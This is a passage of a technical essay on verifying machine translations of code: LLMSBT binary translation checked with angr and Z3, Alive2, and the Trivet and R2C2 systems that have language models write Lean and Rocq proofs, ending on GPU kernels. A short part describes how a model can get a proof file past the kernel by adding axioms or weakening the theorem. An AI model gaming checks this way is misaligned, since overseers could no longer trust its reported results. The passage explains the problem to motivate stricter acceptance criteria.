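3. It looks for each snippet in a database of rules from earlier translations.
4. If no rule fits, GPT-4 explains the snippet and then translates it. The prompt includes similar translations that have already passed the check.
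5. angr and Z3 compare the translation with the original, and the model revises it up to five times if they differ.
6. The system turns an accepted translation into a rule by replacing its registers and constants with placeholders.
7. It joins the translated snippets in their original order and adds extra code around function calls.

A snippet ends at a jump or before any instruction that would write to the same register a second time. Memory counts as one large variable, so a snippet has at most one memory access. These limits keep the check easy. A snippet has only one path, while code with 20 independent branches can have about a million, each with its own formulas.

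The four x86 instructions for `quarter` become three snippets, because `cmovns` and `sar` each write to `eax` again. In LLMSBT's translations, Arm's `x0` and `x8` stand for `rdi` and `rax`, and `w0` and `w8` are their lower halves. A correct translation could look like this:

| Snippet | x86-64 | Arm |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | `test edi, edi` and `lea eax, [rdi+3]` | `tst w0, w0` and `add w8, w0, #3` |
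| 2 | `cmovns eax, edi` | `csel w8, w0, w8, pl` |
| 3 | `sar eax, 2` | `asr w8, w8, #2` |

### Checking one snippet

The first snippet computes x + 3 and sets the processor's flags based on x. The second snippet reads those flags, so the check has to cover them as well as the result. angr puts the same symbol x into `edi` and `w0` and derives a formula for each output, with sums wrapping at 32 bits.

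| Output | x86-64 | Arm |
|---|---|---|
| `eax` / `w8` | x + 3 | x + 3 |
| Sign flag | Top bit of x | Top bit of x |
| Zero flag | 1 if x = 0, otherwise 0 | 1 if x = 0, otherwise 0 |
| Carry flag | 0 | 0 |
| Overflow flag | 0 | 0 |

For each row, Z3 searches for a value of x that makes the two formulas differ. No such value exists here, so the snippets are equivalent.

Suppose the model had written `adds`, a form of `add` that also sets the flags. Arm's sign flag would then hold the top bit of x + 3. Z3 would find a counterexample such as x = −1, for which the x86 flag is 1 and the Arm flag is 0. An inspector can introduce the same rare fault when repairing version B by hand.

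The solver starts without a mapping between Arm and x86 registers, so it tries possible pairings until one works. This is quick because each snippet uses few registers. The system then renames the registers so that every snippet follows the same fixed table of pairings.

x86 has six of these flags and Arm has four. The two without a counterpart are AF, a carry out of the lowest four bits, and PF, which shows whether the lowest byte has an even number of ones. LLMSBT's check ignores both. The researchers confirmed that the programs in their evaluation don't use them, but someone would have to confirm this again for each new program. Compilers do use PF in ordinary code, because x86 sets it when a floating-point comparison involves a NaN.

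### What the rules cost and how fast the programs ran

LLMSBT collected 3,149 rules, and about 95% of them translate three x86 instructions or fewer. GPT-4 used about 2 million tokens, which cost less than $130, or roughly 4 cents per rule. The rules cover 148 different x86-64 instructions, and the project aims to cover 259.

The researchers wrote 68 further rules by hand, about 2% of the total, where GPT-4 had failed. A current model would probably need less help. An experienced developer can write such a rule in minutes because the snippets are short. Z3 checks these rules too, so nobody has to trust the developer's judgement the way they would have to trust an inspector's approval.

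The tests used 23 C programs of up to 38,300 lines, including file compressors, encryption routines and a JSON library. On an rk3588 processor, the translations took 1.03 to 1.86 times as long as programs compiled directly for Arm, with a median of 1.24. QEMU took 3 to 34 times as long and failed on one program.

LLMSBT and ExaGear, Huawei's commercial translator, are closer in speed than the results on small programs suggest. ExaGear took more than 40 times as long as native code on several of those programs, but it translates while the program runs and has to repeat the translation at each launch. It was faster than LLMSBT on four of five longer programs from the SPEC CPU collection.

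All 23 translated programs counted as correct because their output on the test cases matched the originals'. Even if they had been a random sample of C programs, that result would be compatible with a failure rate of up to about 12%. The main reason to trust LLMSBT on other programs is therefore the argument that correct snippets make a correct program.

### The composition argument

Deriving a result about a whole program from separate results about its parts is known as compositional verification. For snippet number i, let sᵢ be the x86 snippet and tᵢ its translation, each as a function from the state of the machine before it runs to the state afterwards. The state consists of registers, flags and memory. Let M be the mapping that turns an x86 state into the corresponding Arm state. The check on each snippet is meant to establish that

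M(sᵢ(σ)) = tᵢ(M(σ)) for every state σ.

For two snippets in a row, this gives

M(s₂(s₁(σ))) = t₂(M(s₁(σ))) = t₂(t₁(M(σ))).

The first equality holds because the second snippet is equivalent to its translation, and the second equality holds because the first snippet is equivalent to its translation. Repeating this argument extends the result to any number of snippets. The result also covers branches and loops, as long as each jump depends on the same flags and leads to the matching label.

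Guess & Sketch has no such argument for whole programs. A proof about a whole function would need less of one, but it is much harder to find. For LLMSBT, the argument has four premises:

- Every snippet is equivalent to its translation.
- Snippets affect each other only through the state that the check compares.
- The extra code around function calls handles the differences between the two processors' conventions.
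- The disassembler recovered the right assembly.

*No More Translation at Runtime* states the second and third as assumptions, and names dependence on correct disassembly as a limitation.

### Is every snippet equivalent?

The evidence is strong for a snippet that the solver has verified. The proof covers every register value, without the 16-bit limit in Guess & Sketch. It assumes that angr describes each instruction correctly, and even mature tools have gaps in their x86 support. QEMU failed on its one program because it didn't recognise a valid `shlx` instruction.

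Reused rules are less certain, because the solver checks a translation with particular registers and constants and the system then applies the rule to others. As the database grows, more snippets get their translation from a rule and fewer go through the solver. Suppose the model translates a multiplication by 4 as a left shift by 2, and Z3 accepts it. If the system replaces the 4 with a placeholder but keeps the shift at 2, the rule will also translate a multiplication by 5 as a left shift by 2, which multiplies by 4. LLMSBT may well avoid this mistake, because it pairs up the operands of the two versions. It would be safer to treat the constant as a symbol during the check, so that the proof covers every value it could take.

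Small error rates matter because a large program uses many rules. If it uses 1,000, and each independently has a 0.1% chance of being wrong, the chance that all of them are right is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%.

In *LEGO-Compiler*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) use a language model to compile C into assembly one block at a time. They prove that correct blocks combine into a correct program, for a simplified language and a translation without optimisation. But they do not prove that the generated blocks are correct. No solver checks what the blocks compute, and the final test is a set of unit tests on the combined code.

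On ExeBench, a large collection of C functions with ten tests each, more than 99% of the translations passed. The system correctly compiled only 25 of 40 programs from Csmith, which generates complicated random C code to find compiler bugs, compared with 4 when the model translated each program in one go. Some of the errors were small. For example, when a program assigned a 32-bit constant to a 16-bit variable, the model copied the whole constant into an instruction with room for only 16 bits.

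### Hidden dependencies between snippets

The researchers say their second premise holds for standard application code and fails only in specialised cases, such as programs that modify their own instructions. It can fail in more ways than they suggest, although a careful translator can deal with most of them.

Snippets that are each correct by their own convention can still form an incorrect program if they represent the carry flag differently. When a subtraction has to borrow, x86 sets this flag and Arm clears it. A translator can keep either convention, but it has to use the same one everywhere. If one snippet stores the flag in Arm's form and the next reads it in x86's form, the program takes the wrong branch.

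Temporary values can also make snippets fail together even when each passes its own check. On x86-64 Linux, a function may use the 128 bytes below the stack pointer, known as the red zone, without reserving them. The unoptimised version of `quarter` keeps x on the stack, and a function that small would normally keep it in the red zone. If a translated snippet runs out of registers and saves a temporary value just below the stack pointer, it could overwrite x, and the next snippet would then load the wrong number. A check that covers only the registers and the memory cell the x86 snippet uses would accept both snippets. The x86-to-Arm translator in *ElevatorII* (Chen, McGowan and Franz, 2026) avoids this by placing temporary values further below the stack pointer.

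A translation with the right formulas can still crash. Arm processors stop with an error if code accesses memory through a stack pointer that isn't a multiple of 16. x86 has no such rule, and its functions often begin by pushing 8 bytes onto the stack. LLMSBT therefore uses register `x28` instead of the stack pointer inside each function.

Making snippets fully independent requires extra computation. x86's `sar` changes the flags and Arm's `asr` does not, so a strict check would reject the third snippet of `quarter` unless the translation also computed the flags, even though nothing reads them afterwards. Translators can skip this computation if they look ahead and confirm that a later instruction overwrites the flags before anything reads them. The snippet's correctness then depends on the surrounding code and on the analysis of that code.

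### Calls to library functions

Translated programs call Arm libraries, which expect arguments and return results in different places than x86 code does. Arm uses `x0` for both the first argument and the result, while x86 uses a separate register for each. Arm also passes eight arguments in registers, while x86 passes six and puts the rest on the stack. LLMSBT moves the values to the expected places before and after each library call. For calls within the program, it also has to save the return address, because x86 puts this address on the stack, while Arm puts it in a register that the next call overwrites.

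This code isn't part of any snippet, so the snippet checks don't cover it. The researchers acknowledge that it may fail for floating-point numbers, vectors and structures. *Deterministic Fully-Static Whole-Binary Translation without Heuristics* (Chen, McGowan and Franz, 2026) describes further problems in Elevator, the predecessor of ElevatorII. A library may call a function in the translated program, as a sorting routine does to compare two items, and the conversion then has to run in reverse. Functions that accept a variable number of arguments store them differently on the two processors, so Elevator needs special code for the affected library routines.

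Data layout can cause the same problem. Linux's `stat` structure, which describes a file, stores the file's mode and number of links in a different order on x86-64 than on 64-bit Arm. Recompiling the C source for Arm would fix the positions, but a program already compiled for x86 has the x86 positions built into its instructions. A snippet that loads the number of links would pass the solver's check because both versions read from the same address, but the program would still get the wrong data on Arm.

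### Did the disassembler get it right?

The solver compares the translation with the disassembler's output, not with the original bytes. If the disassembler makes a mistake, LLMSBT can faithfully translate the wrong program. Guess & Sketch has a similar weakness when it matches a fragment with the wrong piece of source code.

x86 instructions take up between 1 and 15 bytes, and a program can store data among them. The meaning of a byte therefore depends on where the processor starts reading. The bytes B0 C3 load a number into a register, but a jump to the second byte finds C3, which returns from the function. Chen and colleagues wrote a small, legal program that uses both readings. They also cite a proof from 1980, by Nigel Horspool and Nenad Marovac, that separating code from data is in general as hard as the halting problem.

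The disassembler also has to tell addresses from ordinary numbers. If it mistakes a quantity for an address, it replaces the quantity with a label, and its value changes when the code moves. RetroWrite reduces this risk by using information that many modern programs include for the loader. Other researchers have tested RetroWrite extensively.

Elevator avoids the premise by treating every byte as a possible start of an instruction and translating each one, so any jump lands on a translation. The translated code is about 53 times as large as a native Arm version, and in one set of benchmarks it took nearly five times as long to run. ElevatorII is faster, at about 2.5 times the native running time on a newer set of benchmarks, but its code is still 51 times as large.

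However, Elevator has weaker evidence that each piece is correct. Chen and colleagues tested every instruction's translation on more than 100,000 inputs and compared the results with those of an x86 chip. These tests don't depend on angr's description of x86, but they can miss a rare fault that a solver would find.

### What LLMSBT leaves out

The researchers restrict LLMSBT to single-threaded C programs that use ordinary libraries. They exclude:

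- programs with several threads, which are parts that run at the same time and share memory;
- the x87 floating-point instructions, an older x86 design that arranges its registers as a stack;
- C++ features such as exceptions and virtual functions, which make disassembly harder;
- programs that make system calls directly instead of through a library;
- obfuscated programs and programs that modify their own code.

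Most of these need more engineering or better disassembly. Threads are a more serious problem for the composition argument because they can make a program wrong even if all four premises seem to hold.

### Correct snippets, wrong program

Suppose one thread writes some data and then sets a flag to show that the data is ready, while another thread checks the flag and reads the data. The data and the flag both start at 0.

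| Thread 1 | Thread 2 |
|---|---|
| Store 42 in `data` | Load `ready` |
| Store 1 in `ready` | Load `data` |

Thread 2 should never read 1 from `ready` and then 0 from `data`. On x86 it can't, because Thread 1's stores become visible to other threads in program order, and Thread 2's loads also take effect in program order. If Thread 2 reads 1 from `ready`, it then reads 42 from `data`.

Arm and RISC-V allow the bad outcome, as Su and Colvin (2025), in *Weak Memory Model Formalisms*, explain. A processor can save time by carrying out independent instructions in a different order, and each processor considers only its own thread when it decides what is independent. Thread 1's processor may store to `ready` first. Thread 2's may load `data` early, which leads to this sequence:

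1. Thread 2 loads `data` and gets 0.
2. Thread 1 stores 42 in `data`.
3. Thread 1 stores 1 in `ready`.
4. Thread 2 loads `ready` and gets 1.

LLMSBT's splitting rules would put each of these four memory accesses in a separate snippet. Each translation would pass the solver's check, because an x86 store and an Arm store that write 42 to the same address leave the same value in memory. But the joined program can still behave in a way that the original can't.

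The composition argument fails because it depends on each snippet starting in the state the previous one left. With two threads, the other thread can change memory between snippets, and an Arm processor may not complete the snippets in order.

Translators can restore the order with fences, instructions that keep certain memory accesses before the fence from being reordered with those after it. Chakraborty (2020), in *On Architecture to Architecture Mapping for Concurrency*, works out which ones x86 code needs on Armv8:

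| x86 operation | Armv8 translation |
|---|---|
| Load | Load, then a load fence |
| Store | Store fence, then the store |
| Atomic update (read and write in one step) | Full fence, the update, full fence |
| Full fence | Full fence |

In the example, the fence before the second store keeps Thread 1's stores in order, and the fence after the first load does the same for Thread 2's loads. Chakraborty proves that this scheme is sufficient and that, in general, translators can't drop any of its fences. The scheme still allows a store to take effect after a later load from a different address, as x86 does.

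LLMSBT could include these fences in its rules, but its solver check wouldn't detect a missing one. A fence changes no register or memory value, so a snippet's formulas are the same with or without it. The guarantee would have to come from Chakraborty's proof and a separate check that every rule follows the scheme.

Fences also slow programs down. Translators can remove redundant ones, such as a store fence that comes directly after a load fence with no other store before it, but Chen and colleagues note that no algorithm can always find the best placement in a compiled program. Some Arm chips avoid the problem by offering a mode that follows x86's ordering. ElevatorII doesn't yet support threads, though Chen and colleagues expect it could use fences as three earlier translators, Lasagne, Risotto and Arancini, already do.

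Testing is a poor substitute for a proof here. Arm permits the reordering but doesn't require it, so a translation without fences may pass every test on one chip and fail on another, or fail only under certain timings.

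## What does a proof written by a model and checked by machine add?

A checker that compares whole functions avoids most of the premises that LLMSBT needs to join its snippets, but it must handle branches, loops and long calculations. Compiler developers use Alive2, which automatically compares two functions in LLVM IR. When Alive2 can't reach a result, a language model can sometimes write the missing proof, and a small program can check it.

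### How Alive2 compares two functions

Lopes and colleagues built Alive2 to find bugs in the LLVM compiler. It uses translation validation, which means it checks each output of the compiler separately. This is much easier than proving the whole compiler correct.

Alive2 turns the source and target functions into formulas. Each register becomes a pair, made up of a value and a flag that records whether the value is poison. Another flag records whether the function has triggered immediate undefined behaviour. Let v be the returned value, p its poison flag and u the flag for undefined behaviour, with s for the source and t for the target. Leaving memory aside, the target fails to refine the source on an input if

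not uₛ and (uₜ or (not pₛ and (pₜ or vₛ ≠ vₜ))).

The solver Z3 searches for an input that makes this formula true. For version B, the source is `sdiv i32 %x, 4` and the target is `ashr i32 %x, 2`, a right shift that copies the sign bit. Neither has undefined behaviour, and both return poison only if x is poison, so the only condition left to satisfy is vₛ ≠ vₜ, which holds for x = −1, among others. No such input exists for the correct code, so Z3 proves refinement for all 2³² values at once.

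Lopes and colleagues ran the tool on LLVM's test suite and reported 47 new bugs in code that had been passing its tests.

### Timeouts, fixed widths and bounded loops

Many functions are too hard for Z3. While compiling the database program SQLite, Lopes and colleagues checked about 12,200 pairs of functions, with a limit of one minute per solver call. Alive2 proved 2,314 pairs correct and found 38 wrong, but it timed out on 2,102. Most of the rest used features it didn't support.

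Even simple arithmetic can cause a timeout. For unsigned integers, (x / y) · y ≤ x because the left side is x minus the remainder of the division. Liao and colleagues gave Alive2 this claim for 32-bit integers, and it hadn't finished after two hours. Alive2's solver, Z3, breaks each operation into a circuit of single bits, where the argument about the remainder is no longer visible.

Alive2 also checks only one integer width at a time, so a proof for 32 bits doesn't cover 64. LLVM allows any width from 1 bit to about 8 million, and a rule can hold at some widths and fail at others. For example, the correct code for x/4 adds 3 to negative numbers and then shifts right by 2. This works for every width from 4 bits up, but in a 3-bit signed integer the bits of 4 (100) represent −4. For x = −4, the division then gives 1 and the code gives −1. A compiler developer who wants one rule for all widths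 has to find and state the 4-bit minimum.

Loops are the most serious limit. Alive2 unrolls each loop, which means that it replaces the loop with a fixed number of copies of its body. Jelvani, Martin and Nagarakatte (2026), in *Exploring Locally Bounded Translation Validation*, show how a bug can escape this way. Simplified to a single loop, their example is:

```c
for (int i = 0; i < n; i++)
    if (i < 2)                  // only in the new version
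        a[i] += b[i] * c[i];
```

With a bound of 2, Alive2 checks the rounds for i = 0 and i = 1. The added condition is true in both, so the tool reports that the two versions seem to be equivalent. In the third round, i is 2 and the new version skips the addition, so a bound of 3 exposes the bug.

Alive2 excludes inputs that take the loop past the bound, rather than treating the loop as if it stopped there, and proves refinement only for the remaining inputs. In the example with a bound of 2, the proof is valid for n up to 2 and doesn't cover larger arrays.

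A higher bound helps, but the formulas grow quickly. In the full example, this loop sits inside another one, and a bound of 3 for both produces nine copies of the body. Jelvani and colleagues therefore allow a separate bound for each loop. Three rounds of the inner loop and one of the outer need only three copies and still reveal the bug. No fixed bound is enough for every program. When Lopes and colleagues tested Alive2 on 36 known LLVM bugs, it found 29. One of the seven it missed appears only after about 65,000 rounds.

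### Letting a model write the proof

A proof assistant has none of these three limits. It can express statements about every width and any number of rounds, and prove them by algebra and induction. But someone has to write the proof, which is often about ten times as long as the program. Language models can now do much of this writing.

In Lean, the proof assistant that Liao and colleagues use, the claim about division by 4 could look like this, if we leave out poison:

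```lean
theorem quarter_correct (x : BitVec 32) :
    x.sdiv 4 = (if x.slt 0 then x + 3 else x).sshiftRight 2 := by
  sorry
```

The word `sorry` marks a gap in a Lean proof. Lean accepts the file with a warning, so that people can work on one part of a proof at a time. The model must replace `sorry` with a proof. The kernel, a small program at the core of Lean, then checks every step.

We don't need to trust the model, because a wrong step fails the check however convincing it looks. For example, the kernel would reject a formal version of the bogus proof that Claude Opus 4.8 gave Category Labs. No wrong program passes the check if the kernel works and the statement being proved is the right one.

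The kernel's approval isn't quite enough by itself, because a model can also get a file past the kernel without proving the intended claim. Liao and colleagues accept a proof only if it meets four conditions:

1. The kernel accepts it.
2. It contains no `sorry` or `admit`, which does the same thing.
3. It uses no axioms (statements that Lean accepts without proof) apart from Lean's standard ones.
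4. The theorem and the definitions of the two functions are unchanged.

Version B shows why the last two matter. If the model adds an axiom that x / 4 always equals x shifted right by 2, the theorem for version B follows immediately. But so does every other statement, because for x = −1 the axiom implies that 0 equals −1. If the model instead adds the condition x ≥ 0 to the theorem, it can write a valid proof, but of a weaker claim than the one we wanted.

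### Trivet: a scaffold with holes

Liao and colleagues' Trivet (September 2026) checks rewrites of LLVM IR and gives the model as little to do as possible. An ordinary program first generates most of the proof, which they call a scaffold. The program looks for every operation that could cause undefined behaviour or poison and splits the proof into cases. If the source has undefined behaviour, the target may do anything, so the program completes that case automatically. It can usually do the same when the source returns poison.

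The model fills the remaining holes. In each one, it has to show either that the two functions return the same value or that the target doesn't introduce undefined behaviour. For division by 4, the scaffold would deal with a poisoned x and leave the cases x ≥ 0 and x < 0, the two halves of the earlier hand proof. If Lean rejects an attempt, the model receives the error message and tries again.

At the same time, Trivet looks for a counterexample. Here the model only has to propose numbers, such as a width of 32 and x = −1. An ordinary program turns them into a Lean proof that the target doesn't refine the source, and the kernel checks it by calculating both results. The model gets up to five attempts. Trivet stops as soon as Lean accepts either a proof or a counterexample.

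The researchers tested Trivet with GPT-5.5 on 148 rewrites, half of them valid, based on reports in the LLVM project. Each system had up to two hours per rewrite.

| Rewrites | Number | Settled by Trivet | Settled by Alive2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid, one width | 30 | 30 | 20 |
| Invalid, one width | 30 | 30 | 29 |
| Valid, all widths | 30 | 30 | Not supported |
| Invalid, all widths | 30 | 30 | Not supported |
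| Valid, with a loop | 14 | 14 | Not tested |
| Invalid, with a loop | 14 | 13 | Not tested |

Trivet's results on the ten valid rewrites where Alive2 timed out are real progress, but a compiler developer would need Trivet less often than those results suggest. The researchers chose half of the single-width rewrites because Alive2 couldn't settle them within its usual ten seconds. On the 15 easy valid ones, Alive2 took less than a second each, while Trivet typically took almost eight minutes. It makes sense to run the solver first and use a model only when the solver can't settle a rewrite.

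Without the scaffold, GPT-5.5 had to write complete Lean files from scratch and settled 26 fewer rewrites. On the rewrites it settled both with and without the scaffold, the scaffold reduced the average time for a proof by 75.9% and the cost by 88%. For valid rewrites without loops, the average cost fell from $13.23 to $1.47.

Trivet missed one invalid rewrite. The source starts from 0 and adds x to it n times, and the target returns x · n. The two agree for all ordinary numbers. But if x is poison and n is 0, the loop never uses x and returns 0, while the multiplication returns poison. The model did not find this case in its five attempts. Trivet did refute all seven invalid loop rewrites that it tested for all widths. The researchers had derived those seven from the single-width rewrites, so Trivet presumably found a counterexample for the all-width version of this rewrite but not for the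 single-width version.

### One proof for any number of rounds

Trivet's proofs about loops use induction. In one of the examples, the source divides n by a and then divides the result by b through repeated subtraction:

```c
x = n / a;  q = 0;
while (x >= b) { x = x - b;  q = q + 1; }
return q;
```

The target returns n / (a · b). All the numbers are unsigned 64-bit integers, and the rewrite assumes that a · b isn't zero and doesn't overflow. The model has to supply an invariant, and it chose

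q + ⌊x / b⌋ = ⌊n / (a · b)⌋,

where the brackets mean rounding down. It holds at the start, because q is 0 and dividing by a and then by b gives the same result as dividing by a · b. Each round raises q by 1 and lowers ⌊x / b⌋ by 1, so the sum stays the same. When the loop ends, x is smaller than b, the second term is 0, and q is the right answer.

If a and b are both 1, this loop can run for 18 quintillion iterations, and the proof covers all of them. Alive2 would cover only the inputs for which the loop ends within its bound.

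So far Trivet handles only source programs with at most one simple loop and target programs with none. It supports only integers, not floating-point numbers or memory. These limits rule out most of the programs people want to translate.

### R2C2: from C to Rust

Kim, Ryu and Hong (2026) get closer to complete programs in *C-to-Rust Translation Validation at the LLVM IR Level via AI-Assisted Refinement Proof*. Many organisations want to move old C code to Rust, a language that prevents most memory errors, and language models can do the translation. The researchers' tool, R2C2, published in November 2026, tries to prove that the Rust version refines the C version.

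R2C2 compiles both C and Rust to LLVM IR because no existing mathematical description covers the two languages in the same terms. It compares the results in Rocq, the proof assistant that Category Labs also uses. It must also relate data with different layouts. For example, a C function may receive an array as an address and a separate length, while Rust's `Vec` keeps an address, a length and a capacity together in a record. R2C2 treats both as the same list of numbers and describes what library functions such as `sort` do to that list.

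One model matches up the arguments of the two functions. An ordinary program generates most of the proof, much like Trivet's scaffold. A second model, which may edit only its own proof files, writes the part specific to the code being verified. Rocq checks the result, and R2C2 confirms that the proof has no gaps or added axioms.

Unlike Trivet, R2C2 can handle loops on both sides. One example looks for duplicates in a sorted list. The C loop compares element i with the one before it, and the Rust version slides a window of two elements along the list. According to the proof, the window always starts at position i − 1. In each round, either both loops stop with the same answer or both move on by one, so they agree however long the list is.

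Kim and colleagues had GPT-6-Sol translate 519 C programs, which averaged 13 lines and ran to at most 154. GPT-6.1-Sol then wrote the proofs. R2C2 proved 486 translations correct, reported a counterexample for 26, and failed on 7 because they used features it doesn't support.

Excluding the seven failures, checks took 23.3 minutes and cost $2.91 on average. Half took 13 minutes or less, but checking a program with three nested loops took more than five and a half hours and cost $44.31. In a comparison on 21 programs, GPT-6.1-Terra had the lowest price per token but cost more than GPT-6.1-Sol at every level of difficulty and failed to finish one program within six hours.

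The 94% success rate probably won't carry over to other C code, because Kim and colleagues chose which data layouts and library functions to support by looking at these same 519 programs. R2C2 also succeeded on an image library with 312 lines of C, but the proof for reading an image took 12.6 hours and the proof for writing one took 7.

### Three real bugs

One of the counterexamples is a string of 2³² + 3 characters, which takes up more than 4 gigabytes. The C program stores the string's length in a 32-bit integer, which keeps only the lowest 32 bits, so the stored length is 3. The program then creates a four-element array and copies three characters into it.

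The Rust translation makes the same mistake about the length and also creates four places, but its loop runs over the whole string instead of counting to 3. At the fourth character it tries to write past the end of the array, and Rust stops the program. The two versions agree on every string anyone is likely to test, so neither a test suite nor a bounded check would normally reveal the difference.

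The other two faulty translations involve running out of memory. C's `calloc` returns a null pointer when allocation fails, and the program can carry on. Rust's `vec!` stops the program instead. This is strictly a change in behaviour, but many programmers would accept it because `vec!` is the normal way to create an array in Rust. Kim and colleagues point out that a user could tell R2C2 to assume memory never runs out.

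### Why 23 counterexamples were false

When Kim and colleagues examined the 26 counterexamples by hand, they found that only these three were genuine. The other 23 came from undefined behaviour in C, 20 of them from signed overflow. In one case, a program creates a table with `sum + 1` columns. R2C2 proposed the largest 32-bit integer as the value of `sum`:

| Program | `sum + 1` | What happens |
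|---|---|---|
| C source | Undefined | Any behaviour is allowed |
| LLVM IR from C | Wraps to −2³¹ | Reads the bits as 2³¹ and creates the table |
| LLVM IR from Rust | Wraps to −2³¹ | Extends it to a huge 64-bit number and stops |

The Rust program does refine the C source, because the source allows any behaviour here. But the C compiler replaced the undefined behaviour with a definite one, as it is allowed to. R2C2 checks the Rust program against only the compiled version, so it requires behaviour that the C source doesn't.

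This problem mostly makes R2C2 too strict rather than too lenient. If the C compiler is correct, its output refines the source, so a Rust program that refines the output also refines the source. However, some correct translations have no proof at this level.

A false counterexample doesn't show that a translation is correct either. R2C2 stopped when it found one, so the translation may still have real bugs on other inputs. R2C2 settled 489 of the 519 translations, and 30 remain open.

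### Comparison with VERT and RustAssure

Kim and colleagues gave the same translations to two earlier tools. VERT runs random tests and then a bounded check that follows each loop for up to 14 rounds, with two minutes for each stage. RustAssure runs both programs on symbols instead of numbers for up to three hours and compares the resulting formulas.

| Verdict | R2C2 | VERT | RustAssure |
|---|---|---|---|
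| Accepted | 486 | 158 | 147 |
| Reported a difference | 26 | 132 | 74 |
| No result | 7 | 229 | 298 |

Acceptance by either of the two older tools means less, because they check only some inputs and a limited number of rounds. They also raised many false alarms. VERT reported counterexamples for 120 translations that R2C2 proved correct, and all were false. In 65 cases it passed the function an impossible input, such as an array with the wrong length. In 32 it required equal results where C has undefined behaviour, and in 23 it mistakenly changed the program while preparing it.

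Neither tool found a valid counterexample for the three faulty translations, but neither accepted them, so these translations aren't examples of a bounded check approving wrong code. In practice, R2C2 reached a verdict far more often than VERT. It also used much more computing time, and VERT might have settled more cases with a longer time limit.

### What people still decide

People, not the model or the proof assistant, choose what to prove. For each of the 519 programs, Kim and colleagues decided by hand which inputs the proof had to cover. R2C2 offers a list of restrictions for this purpose, such as requiring a number to be non-negative, a list to be non-empty, or a string to contain only digits.

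These choices can change R2C2's result. If someone translates `quarter` into Rust as a plain right shift, R2C2 should find a counterexample such as x = −1. But if the user selects "nonnegative" for x, the same translation is correct and R2C2 can prove it.

The three systems therefore give different guarantees, even though all of them prove refinement:

| System | Inputs covered | Main assumptions | Checker |
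|---|---|---|---|
| Alive2 | Those at one width for which the loops end within the bound | Its formulas describe LLVM IR correctly | Z3 |
| Trivet | All, at every width that the theorem allows | Its Lean definitions describe LLVM IR correctly | Lean's kernel |
| R2C2 | All that the user allows | Its descriptions of LLVM IR and the library functions are correct | Rocq's kernel |

R2C2's proof is about compiled code, so anyone who wants to apply it to the C and Rust source also has to trust both compilers.

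People also have to judge whether the counterexamples are valid. R2C2 runs both programs on each proposed input and rejects the input if the compiled C program has undefined behaviour, but it can't detect undefined behaviour that the compiler has already removed. A person has to check the C source for that, though only for 26 of the 519 translations.

### From a failed proof to a repair

When Lean or Rocq rejects a proof, the model revises the proof without changing the code. Most rejections mean only that the model made a mistake in its argument. But the place where a proof gets stuck can reveal a bug, as it did earlier for version B. There it pointed to the inputs that go wrong and suggested the repair, because adding 3 first would make the step work.

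A confirmed counterexample means either the code or the claim has to change. Trivet and R2C2 stop here and report the result. To continue, someone has to pass the counterexample to the model that wrote the translation and then check the new version from the beginning. The old proof doesn't apply to the new code, although parts of it may be reusable.

*Leveraging Large Language Models for Generalizing Peephole Optimizations* (Liao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for generalising the small rewrite rules that compilers use. A model turns a single example into a general rule, and a formal check either accepts the rule or sends the model feedback for another attempt. The system generalised 90 of 102 examples.

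One possible repair here is to narrow the claim. For example, if a model proposes replacing multiplication by any constant with a left shift, a counterexample with the constant 3 would show that the rule needs the condition that the constant is a power of two.

Often, though, the checker runs out of time before finding a proof or a counterexample, which leaves the question open. In the Trivet experiment, Alive2 timed out on ten valid rewrites and one invalid one. A model's failure to find a proof also leaves the question open. Without the scaffold, GPT-5.5 failed to prove 15 rewrites, all of them valid, and the C program that GPT-6.1-Terra failed to prove was also correct, since three other models proved it.

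Giving the solver more time may not help much. When Lopes and colleagues raised Alive2's time limit from one minute to five, it proved less than 5% more pairs correct. A different method, such as a proof by algebra instead of a search over bits, is more likely to work.

A pipeline that must never accept wrong code has to treat a timeout as a rejection. In the Trivet experiment, timeouts were ten times as common among valid rewrites as among invalid ones, probably because a single input is enough to refute a rewrite. But Alive2 did time out on one invalid rewrite, which would have been accepted if surviving a long search for counterexamples had been enough.

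## Do the proofs reach GPU code and whole compiled libraries?

The largest program that R2C2 proved correct had 312 lines of C. GPU programs are harder to prove correct because they run thousands of threads at once and mostly use floating-point numbers, which Trivet doesn't support. Compiled libraries are harder to prove correct because they can have tens of thousands of machine instructions. Researchers published proofs about both in 2026, but what the proofs guarantee varies a lot.

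### Threads, barriers and data races

A GPU kernel is a function that a graphics processor runs in many threads at once, and each thread usually computes a small part of the output. Nvidia's processors group threads into blocks of up to 1,024, and the threads in a block share a small, fast memory.

Driscoll, Dubey and colleagues (2026), in *Equivalence Checking of ML GPU Kernels*, use softmax as an example. It turns a list of numbers into positive shares that add up to 1. For four numbers, the formula is

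yᵢ = e^(xᵢ) / (e^(x₀) + e^(x₁) + e^(x₂) + e^(x₃)).

In a simple kernel with four threads, thread i computes e^(xᵢ) and stores it in position i of a shared array. Each thread then reads all four values and divides its own by their sum. Between storing and reading, the threads have to wait at a barrier, an instruction that no thread passes until all have reached it. Without it, thread 0 could read position 1 before thread 1 has written to it. This is a data race, which occurs when two threads access the same memory location, at least one of them writes to it, and nothing determines which goes first.

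A race, like the memory reordering that Arm permits, can stay hidden because the threads happen to run in a harmless order on the test chip. Driscoll and colleagues mention a widely cited GPU tutorial whose code relies on threads in a group of 32 synchronising automatically. Nvidia removed that behaviour after CUDA 9.0.

### Why the order of a sum matters

As the earlier example with 10¹⁶ showed, the order of additions can change a floating-point sum. A 32-bit floating-point number has 24 significant binary digits, so just above 2²⁴, or 16,777,216, it can represent only even integers:

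(16,777,216 + 1) + 1 = 16,777,216

16,777,216 + (1 + 1) = 16,777,218

On the first line, rounding removes each 1 as soon as it is added. Fast kernels routinely reorder sums, because each thread adds up part of a list and the kernel then combines the parts. Their output therefore almost never matches the original's bit for bit, so tests must allow a tolerance, like the one that let two kernels pass without doing the computation.

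A verifier can treat numbers as exact real numbers, so that the order of addition doesn't matter, or it can model rounding, so that a reordered sum counts as a different function. Driscoll and colleagues' checker, Volta, and *LARK* (Zhang, Nie and colleagues, 2026) both use real numbers. ProofWright (Chatterjee and colleagues, 2025) mostly does too. Browne and colleagues model rounding.

| System | Safety properties proved | Output proved equal to | Arithmetic |
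|---|---|---|---|
| Volta | No races or deadlocks | That of a reference kernel | Real numbers |
| ProofWright | No races or invalid memory accesses | PyTorch's, for some simple kernels | Real numbers or integers |
| LARK | No races | PyTorch's | Real numbers |
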